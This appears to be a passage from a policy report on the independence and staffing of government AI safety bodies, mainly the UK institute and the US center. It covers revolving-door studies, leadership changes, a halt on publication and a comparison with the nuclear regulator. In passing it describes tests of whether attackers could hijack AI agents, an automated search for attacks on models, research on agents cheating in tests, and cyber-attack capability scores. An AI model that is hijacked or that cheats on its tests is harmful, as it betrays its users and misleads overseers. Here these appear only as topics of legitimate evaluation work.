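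This makes it harder to predict what a given number of extra staff would achieve. More engineers at the FAA could have applied an existing method, but some of the extra staff at an AI body would first have to invent one. AI bodies therefore have reason to hire people who can do original research, and not to judge them only by how many company claims they confirm or reject.

Legal powers affect what an agency's experts can achieve. The NRA's geologists could keep a reactor shut, but the UK institute's researchers cannot keep a model off the market. NIST's history suggests that a body without such powers can still have a lot of influence, good or bad. NIST could not force private companies to use Dual_EC_DRBG, but more than 50 products that went through its testing programme included the generator, partly because companies wanted official approval.

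Aviation regulators also learned from accidents what they had missed when reviewing designs. Investigators had flight recorders from both 737 MAX aircraft and could compare two crashes of the same design that happened within five months of each other. AI incidents so far have been fewer and harder to interpret, and a company may have replaced the model involved before anyone finishes an investigation. Until there is a longer record, a body whose staff misjudge a model may not find out for years, or until the harm is severe.

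AI bodies also have little time to test a model before release. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, whereas the 737 MAX took about five years to certify, which gave the FAA plenty of time to hire an engineer or ask another question about MCAS. An AI body can't recruit and vet people in a few days, so it has to employ the right ones before the model arrives.

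NIST's open competitions may be the hardest of these remedies to copy. Cryptographers could attack each other's designs because every entrant had to publish its method in full. AI companies keep their leading models secret, so outside researchers cannot examine them in the same way. Governments could still hold open competitions for testing methods, or for safeguards on models that anyone can download.

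## Conflicts of interest when staff come from AI companies

The people who know most about testing a frontier model have often helped to build one. They may still own shares in their old company, have friends there or hope to go back. A government AI safety body will struggle to tell whether companies' claims are true without hiring such people, but if it does hire them, it has to make sure these ties don't affect its findings.

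Several of the UK institute's leaders had ties to AI companies. Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung had both worked at OpenAI. The institute published blunt results on OpenAI's models, which is some evidence that nobody was protecting the company.

### Four risks

Financial interest is the most obvious risk. A researcher with shares in Anthropic gains if a favourable report on the company raises their value, and perhaps also if a harsh report damages OpenAI. It can be hard to say which result a shareholder would want, because even a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking could help its developer by showing customers and investors how powerful the model is.

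People who have never worked in the industry can still be influenced by the hope of a job there. A tester on a two-year contract may want offers from several AI companies and so have a reason not to offend any of them.

Personal loyalty may lead someone who spent years on a company's safety team to accept its explanation for a bad result more readily than an outsider would. A person who left the company after a quarrel may judge it too harshly.

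Shared assumptions are the hardest risk to detect, because they can exist even when nobody stands to gain. A researcher who owns no shares in a former employer and has no wish to return may still see the subject as former colleagues do. The researcher may consider biological weapons the central danger and unfair hiring software a minor one, or assume that a company should release a model once it has passed certain tests. These views may be right, but they are unlikely to be checked if everyone in the body shares them.

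Policy officials are less likely to own shares from a job at an AI company, but they also deal with these companies and can go to work for them. DSIT published the terms on which three people in AI posts left in 2025:

| Former post | New employer | Time between jobs | Limits on lobbying the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy | Anthropic | 18 days | One year, and no contact at all for the first three months |
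| Director, AI opportunities and AI policy | Nscale, a data-centre company | Start date not yet fixed | One year |
| Head of AI engineering | Anthropic | None; started the next day | None listed |

DSIT told all three not to use privileged information from their time in government. It did not list any of them as UK institute staff. The engineer had the lightest conditions, perhaps because he was joining Anthropic's technical staff, while the deputy director was taking a job that involved dealing with governments.

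Political appointees make similar moves. Lord Booth-Smith, once chief of staff at 10 Downing Street, joined Anthropic's external affairs team in May 2025, a year after leaving government, according to *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) by ACOBA, the committee that then advised on such appointments. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest".

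### Studies of the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. The clearest evidence that it can bias decisions comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

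In one study, patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. The result held after controlling for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm usually was. Examiners could not have picked the easiest applications from those firms, because the patent office assigned applications more or less at random within each specialist unit.

Patent examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer, and the main effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, as other inventors cited patents granted to a future employer 21% to 27% less often. An examiner may prefer not to annoy a firm that could offer a job, and Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that none of this requires a secret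 deal.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, mostly behaved differently. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If the prospect of these jobs had made them lenient, their cases should have ended in lighter penalties.

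SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while they worked there. An earlier version of the study, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), compared lawyers who joined a firm that did an average amount of this work with lawyers who joined a firm that did more of it than three-quarters of the others. Those who joined the more specialised firm had won 28% more in damages and had been about 7% more likely to charge the chief executive. Firms that fight the SEC want to hire people who are good at the SEC's job, so an ambitious SEC lawyer has a reason to show skill.

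Enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers worked in Washington or when the law firms employed many former SEC staff, which suggests that personal contacts can matter. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms got much the same results as other lawyers. That is mildly reassuring about hiring from industry. But the study covered only cases that the SEC had already filed, and a lawyer who wanted to help a company might have persuaded colleagues not to file a case against it.

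A newer study, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), covered the whole civilian workforce of the US government from 2004 to 2021. For a year after leaving, federal employees who earned more than a set limit ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer. The study found unusually large numbers of staff just below that limit in 33 agencies. It estimated that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the limit, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay to stay under it, evidently with their next job in mind.

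The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013. After the exemption ended, its better-paid lawyers had fewer outside options and pursued more enforcement. This suggests that the prospect of outside jobs had made them more lenient, whereas deHaan and colleagues had mostly found that it made SEC lawyers tougher. The two studies covered different years and measured different things, and both effects may be real. Lawyers who hope to leave for outside jobs might bring fewer cases but work hard to win the ones they bring.

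Attacking a model's safeguards is more like the SEC lawyers' work than the patent examiners', because a tester who breaks through in a few hours shows AI companies that they are worth hiring. Staff have more room to do favours when they decide, for example, which models to test first, how strongly to word a warning and whether to publish it. AI companies are also hiring eagerly and pay far more than government, whereas a newly qualified patent attorney earned at most about twice as much as an examiner. But the UK institute cannot approve or ban anything, so a favour from one of its staff is worth less to a company than a patent.

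### Safeguards in use

Selling shares addresses only financial conflicts of interest. When Hogarth became chair in June 2023, he held four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, another AI company, although DSIT thought it was outside the taskforce's scope. He sold at June 2023 prices regardless of the sale date, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he took office.

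Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. A $100,000 stake at the lower valuation would have grown to as much as $22.5 million, less any dilution from new shares. A wealthy investor can afford such a choice more easily than a young engineer whose shares are most of their savings, so a strict rule on share sales could put off many of the people the institute wants.

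Recusal means staying out of decisions in which one has an interest. Hogarth agreed to take no part in buying from companies in which he had a stake. He also remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. Recusal works well for a part-time chair but is harder for a researcher, because only a few companies build frontier models. A former Anthropic engineer who could not work on Anthropic's models would miss some of the institute's most important tests, where the engineer's knowledge is most useful. The institute could let the engineer help design a test and have someone else score it and write the conclusions.

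Disclosure lets outsiders judge a conflict of interest only if it is detailed enough. In September 2023 a House of Lords committee asked how DSIT had dealt with Hogarth's investments. The department's most senior official at the time replied in October with a summary and said the full statement was commercially sensitive (Munby, 2023). DSIT later published the list of companies. The code that required Hogarth to declare his interests applies to board members of public bodies, so it does not require the institute to publish its researchers' shareholdings.

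Of these safeguards, only mixed teams do much to counter shared assumptions. The UK institute employs people from intelligence agencies and universities as well as technology companies, and neither of the men who signed its November warning came from an AI company. A colleague from GCHQ may ask why a test ignores an attack that spies use, and a former OpenAI researcher may be quick to spot a weak explanation from Anthropic. But the mix helps only if colleagues from other backgrounds, including officials, can follow the experiments well enough to challenge them.

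### Waiting periods and the November 2026 review

Waiting periods are meant to stop people from using their last months in government to please a new employer, or their first months outside it to exploit old contacts. In Britain, the government's guidance on *Business Appointment Rules for Crown servants* requires people who leave to check whether a new job needs approval. This requirement lasts one year for people at grade 6 or below and two years for most senior civil servants. The rules do not automatically bar anyone from a job, as the departures from DSIT show, and most of the conditions concern lobbying and confidential information.

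American law also restricts former officials' contact with government more than their employment. They can never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as an investigation, in which they played a substantial part. Senior staff also face a one-year ban on asking their old agency for official action. Neither rule covers help that involves no contact with the government, so a former tester could explain to an AI company how a government test works, although secrecy rules might forbid it.

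In October 2025, British ministers asked the Civil Service Commission to advise on the jobs that the most senior officials and special advisers take after leaving government, and to recommend improvements to the rules. The Commission began a review in April 2026, according to its *Advising on exits* (2026), and opened a public consultation in June. In September it published its first audit of how departments apply the rules to all other staff.

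The Civil Service Commission published the review on 17 November. It recommended ways to "modernise" how the government manages the departures of senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers, and said the rules should be robust, proportionate and suited to modern careers. The review is most relevant to the institute's directors and to the ministerial advisers who deal with AI companies. The September audit may matter more for most of the institute's researchers, who are below that level and whose department decides on their next jobs.

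Enforcement has long been weak. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reported that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, urged the government in July 2026 to explore sanctions for people who break the rules. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had earlier proposed writing the restrictions into employment contracts. Recruits would then know before joining what they could do after leaving, and the government could enforce the restrictions as contract terms. This would suit researchers on two-year contracts, who usually know from the start that they will need another job.

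### What stricter rules would do to recruitment

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their data to model how American officials would respond to different rules. "Leniency" here means how much easier officials go on companies because of future jobs.

| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year restriction | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
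| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

Changing the waiting period makes little difference either way, partly because staff can avoid it by keeping their pay below the limit. Detecting leniency works far better but deters more recruits. These model estimates concern a ban on contacting a former agency. A ban on joining an AI company at all would probably deter many more people.

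If the UK institute barred people from working for any AI company for a year after they left, someone with a $2 million offer might lose up to $2 million, on top of the pay they gave up to join. Their knowledge of how companies build models would also go out of date. The institute could reduce the financial loss by paying people while they waited. If 50 researchers left each year and all received six months' pay at the top salary, this would cost about £3.6 million, or 6% of the institute's annual budget. The true cost would be lower, since many earn less and some go to universities.

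In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, abolished a rule that required former staff to get clearance before working on certain matters. In *Rules of Practice* (2026), the FTC said the rule had made it harder to hire economists and technologists, who faced no such restriction at other agencies. It gave no hiring figures, and it had other reasons for the change, including that the rule duplicated existing law. Such a rule would probably deter AI researchers even more, because they have more and better-paid alternatives.

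An AI safety body could detect leniency without restricting where its staff work next. It could decide in advance which results would justify a warning, record who asks to soften a report, and have a second team repeat some tests. The UK institute already approves experiments in advance, which makes it harder for one person to bias the results.

### The critics' case

Critics object to institutional ties with AI companies as well as to individual conflicts. When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned against superficial checks on AI for military use. She argued that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships" (Khlaaf, 2025). The UK institute depends on such partnerships for access to models, and AI companies help to fund its grants for alignment research, so keeping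 former company staff away from particular tests would not meet her objection.

A related charge is that people linked to a few companies, or to the few philanthropic donors who pay for much of the research on extreme AI risks, narrow a public body's agenda. They may concentrate on the dangers their own circle discusses and neglect discrimination, lost jobs or the companies' power. The institute recruits through the AI safety community, which makes this plausible. Research on financial regulation raises a similar concern about leaders as well as junior staff. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) shifted attention from the SEC's departing lawyers to its senior officials, and a later summary, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), described the danger at that level as cultural bias.

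The UK institute's history only partly supports the charge. Ministers, not staff, moved its stated focus away from bias and discrimination in 2025, and its researchers have also studied political persuasion, which is not usually listed among catastrophic risks. Staff may have welcomed the narrower focus, but ministers would have given other researchers the same instructions.

Defenders reply that a body without industry experience depends on what companies choose to tell it, as the FAA did with Boeing. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as Prime Minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Critics can answer that the companies' former colleagues are not ideal assessors either. The government could exclude them, and Collin Burns lost his post at the US center over his past at Anthropic, but it would still need people who understand the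 work.

The best evidence on choosing between biased experts and impartial outsiders comes from medical research. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined how scientists judged grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were more biased about projects in their own area, but also better at telling good ones from bad. The benefit slightly outweighed the harm, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have led to worse decisions. But those reviewers were choosing among proposals within their field. Whether a government should spend its next million pounds on addressing biological weapons or unfair hiring software is a different kind of question, and experience at an AI company gives a researcher no special authority to answer it.

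## Political control of the US center

Collin Burns lost his post as head of the US center in April 2026, and other heads have also left early. The Biden administration created the center by executive action in November 2023. No law fixes its tasks or protects its director, so a later administration could rename it, replace its head and change its work without asking Congress. Under Donald Trump, the center has had a head with political experience, one with a strong research record and one with a long career managing science, and none of them lasted more than about three months of his presidency.

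### The first team

In February 2024 the Commerce Department made Elizabeth Kelly the center's first director. She was a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy and helped write his 2023 executive order on AI. Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST engineer who had led the agency's work on a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, became chief technology officer. Paul Christiano joined in April as head of AI safety. He had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit that tested early frontier models.

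Christiano's appointment was controversial before the department announced it. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST scientists and other staff had threatened to resign over it. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on extreme AI risks, and reportedly feared that the appointment would hurt NIST's reputation for objectivity. The story is weak evidence of a revolt, because VentureBeat relied on anonymous sources and the department went ahead with the appointment. The staff's reported worry does resemble the criticism that people from one circle have narrowed the UK institute's agenda.

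The center did a lot in its first year. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST also announced joint testing with the UK institute and draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks. In November, the center set up a taskforce for security, health and energy agencies to share expertise on dangerous uses of AI.

### A new president and a new name

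Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Kelly left about two weeks later and later joined Anthropic. In February the administration left the center's staff out of its delegation to an international AI summit in Paris. Kelly's connections had been useful while Biden was president, but the people she knew no longer had any power.

The center's technical staff were vulnerable in a different way, because most had joined recently enough to be easy to dismiss. In February, NIST staff were preparing for the loss of 497 jobs across the agency, and many expected the cuts to cripple the center. NIST dismissed only about 70 people, in early March, and published no separate figure for the center. The threat could still have done damage, because engineers with offers from AI companies had a reason to leave before learning who would be dismissed.

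Career officials later lost some of their job protection as well. In June 2026 the White House made it much easier to fire about 8,000 federal workers in jobs it considered influential in policy, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). An official who advises on AI is therefore more likely to be affected than an engineer who writes tests.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The practical changes were smaller than his remarks implied. NIST's acting director, Burkhardt, told its advisory committee that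 the center would stay inside NIST and be the AI industry's main point of contact for testing (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

The center also got new work that suited the administration. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named NIST in more than 25 of its recommendations, including one to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. That September, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November it evaluated another Chinese model, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model was China's most capable so far but still behind the leading American ones.

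By March 2026, the center's researchers had also built a copy of a Google office suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to test whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent. Another of their systems automatically searched for attacks and improved the ones that worked, so that the center could compare how much effort it took to break into different models. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) also listed research on how AI agents cheat in tests and draft guidelines on evaluation. A request for information about the security of AI agents had drawn about 400 responses.

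The center therefore survived its first year under Trump with much of its technical work intact. The work's usefulness in competition with China helped, and its quality may have too. A body with equally good researchers that had insisted on studying discrimination would probably have done worse.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Burns would have been the first AI researcher to lead the center. He had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Washington Post reported that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. He was in the job for four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

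In the Commerce Department's milder account, reported by Mitchell, the department had chosen Burns but decided on Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Both accounts may be accurate, since a new director can start work before completing the formalities. In both, the department wanted Burns and then changed its mind, with no mention of doubts about his ability.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns had just left Anthropic, which was a reasonable objection to putting him in charge of testing its rivals, but the government could have addressed it through recusal or a sale of shares. If the Post was right about the reason, Burns's strong research record did not protect him once the White House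 objected to his former employer.

Fall was a safer choice politically. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, after senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He had long experience managing scientists, but not researching frontier AI.

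In early May, soon after Fall took over, the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's action plan. Such agreements can give the center early access to models and exempt it from the terms of service that normally forbid customers to attack a model's safeguards. In return, the center shares its results with the company in confidence. The center now had agreements with most of the leading American developers, a considerable achievement for a small body with no legal powers.

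Later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements apparently continued, because two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

The limits of Fall's influence became clear in June, when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. The center seems to have tested a model only days before the controls took effect, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the models could do. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

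Other people had more say. Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had earlier helped restore contact with Anthropic. She and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to the models at a summit of world leaders.

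Export controls affect trade and diplomacy as well as safety, so one would expect Cabinet members to make the final decision. It is worrying, though, that the government apparently paid little attention to relevant results from its own testing body. The center had Paul Christiano, who was still its head of AI safety that summer, and what Transformer called some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody there had Bessent's access to the president.

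Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*, though the department had not described it that way when it announced him in April. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

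| Head | Background | Time in post |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Lawyer and White House policy adviser | February 2024 to February 2025 |
| Collin Burns | AI researcher | About four days in April 2026 |
| Chris Fall | Science administrator | April to July 2026 |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Engineer and university dean | Since July 2026, while also running NIST |

The three departures do not show which background is safest, because each head left in different circumstances and the administration's aims kept changing. Fall had worked for Trump before and had not come from an AI company, but he still spent less time in charge than the average political appointee in Lewis's study, who stayed for well over a year. If long service helps a head run a programme well, the center has had little chance to benefit.

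### The halt on publication

Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity of advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It called for a system in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what such models could do in a cyberattack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

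This was a large change from March, when the center chaired the taskforce on national security testing and the NSA was one of its members. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. It also reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The center was to continue testing and sharing results inside government.

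The reported reason was concern that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out attack details, as the UK institute does, but a weaker one for withholding a whole report, because general findings about a model's abilities can help customers and network owners protect themselves.

The first public objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Budd (2026). In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. He supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that published findings help other researchers. He also noted that the center's reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. His letter suggests that the center had support in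 the president's party, at least for its tests of Chinese products.

Despite the pause, the center released an assessment on 17 July of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. In *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), NIST judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison, and they allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

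Six days later the center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It had come out only a week before, and Moonshot planned to make it available for download by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included results from The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network:

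| Model | Average step reached | Attacks on a web browser's software (ExploitBench score) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | Not given as a single score |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts. In the browser test, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's computer. The best American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached that outcome in about 20 of 41 tasks on average. The testers described the findings as preliminary because problems with Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 had limited them to a few tests.

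These reports show that the center could still do fast and useful work in July. Both were about Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison, so the limit probably applied to American models. The administration may have exempted foreign models, or it may have decided case by case. Its motive could have been either to keep sensitive results on American models from leaking or to spare American companies embarrassment.

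On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. Citing press reports, Khanna (2026) said the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer contained findings on propaganda and censorship, although Trump's action plan had asked for this research. He asked whether the center would test for propaganda and censorship in future. He also asked the department to justify the loss of two directors, the removal of information about the testing agreements and the block on the center's reports.

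Khanna's letter said the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and Fall, but the Commerce Department said Fall had resigned. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had not responded to specific questions about it. The center's web page, updated after its second name change, still listed the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as its latest news.

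The center could still advise other agencies after the halt, and ministers in many countries receive technical advice that the public never sees. But the halt made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government had ignored a warning. It also took away one of the center's few sources of influence, because a company that fears a critical public report has a reason to fix a problem even when nobody can order it to.

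### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which he preferred (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The second renaming mattered less to the center than the first because it resulted from a government-wide change in vocabulary. The new force could affect the center more, since Clayton's job is to coordinate federal work on AI.

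On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. That invitation would have come around April, when Burns lost his job, and would explain why Budd addressed his June letter to them and only copied Lutnick.

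By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, though the center formally remained part of the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line can be harder to oversee than a transfer, because Congress may not know whether to question the Commerce Secretary or the White House about a particular decision.

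Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could do this work. Critics can point to Burns's removal and the halt on publication, both of which happened while the center's researchers were still doing good work. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal research group that often criticises Trump, had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. But there is no public evidence that anyone has altered any of the center's test results.

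Others think the center has more to gain from being near the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports this, because the center's findings had little influence from inside NIST. As the Prime Minister's adviser, Jade Leung gave the UK institute's researchers a similar route to decision-makers, but the institute still continued to publish.

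Being close to the White House carries risks even for those who want influence. Cairncross and Bessent had clashed over AI policy in June. Cairncross complained that the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent's allies accused Cairncross of a lack of urgency. If a testing body reports to one side of such a dispute, the other side may be less willing to believe it. The White House was also losing some of its AI advisers, so the center's staff might have found few people there who could follow a technical argument.

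The center had not received more money by November, either. Transformer reported that a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, raised the center's annual total from $10 million to about $15 million. The UK institute still had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Recent safety reports from Anthropic and OpenAI listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The difference in resources could explain this even if there was no political interference.

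Congress controls most of the center's funding, so closer ties to the White House would bring much more money only if the president asked for it and lawmakers agreed. In the summer of 2026 the House Science Committee worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would authorise $20 million and put the center's existing role into law. Another draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed $100 million. It would also have moved the center out of NIST and had it license private auditors of AI models.

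Some lawmakers had discussed moving the center to another department because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. A similar conflict, between promoting an industry and overseeing its safety, led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Supporters of the bills also hoped that establishing the center in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish and more attractive to recruits.

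### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, has most of the legal protection that the center lacks. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law allows the president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission's budget is more than $900 million a year, mostly from fees paid by the companies it regulates.

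| | US center | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive action | Act of Congress |
| Protection for its leaders | None | Removal only for listed reasons |
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress | More than $900 million a year, mostly from fees |
| Power over companies | None; voluntary agreements | Can refuse or withdraw a reactor's licence |

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had dismissed him without cause and contrary to law. The White House said the president could remove people who work in the executive branch. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, announced the next month that she would resign to spend more time with her family. For a time that summer, the commission had only three members.

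The courts had already shown that they might not protect someone in Hanson's position. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two labour and employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although Congress had protected them in much the same way as the nuclear commissioners. In July the Court let him do the same to three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. These orders were temporary and did not concern the nuclear regulator, but an official kept out of office during a challenge may lose much of a fixed term even if they win. The Court did not hear full arguments on a similar dismissal, at the Federal Trade Commission, until December.

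Trump had also tried to change how the nuclear regulator worked. An executive order of May 2025 required it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules, and reconsider its standard assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Scientists disagree about how well this assumption holds at very low doses, so Trump had reason to ask for a review. But the order made clear which answer he preferred, which made it harder for the regulator's scientists to reach their own conclusion. A separate order required independent agencies to send important new rules to the White House for review.

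The regulator lost experienced staff at the same time. The Financial Times reported that almost 200 people, out of a workforce of under 3,000, left between January and the summer of 2025. Some had probably planned to retire, and the government was encouraging resignations throughout its workforce. But they left just as the regulator had to review more reactor designs in less time, and inspectors and reactor engineers take years to train. Losing a commissioner early may therefore do less lasting harm than losing these specialists.

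Political control sometimes left experts in charge. In early 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh, a former head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor licensing office, the commission's chairman. Nieh had stronger technical credentials than most political appointees. But a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can keep choosing among qualified people until he finds one who shares his aims, so technical qualifications alone do not make a regulator independent.

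Trump could remove a commissioner from the nuclear regulator and press it to work faster, but companies still needed its licence to build and run a commercial reactor, and only Congress could abolish that requirement. The US center has no such legal power. The regulator also normally has to publish its reasons for granting a licence and allow affected people to challenge it. If Congress wants to protect the center, a duty to publish test results might therefore achieve more than a fixed term for its director. The administration could still replace the director, but it could not keep the results secret without breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it.
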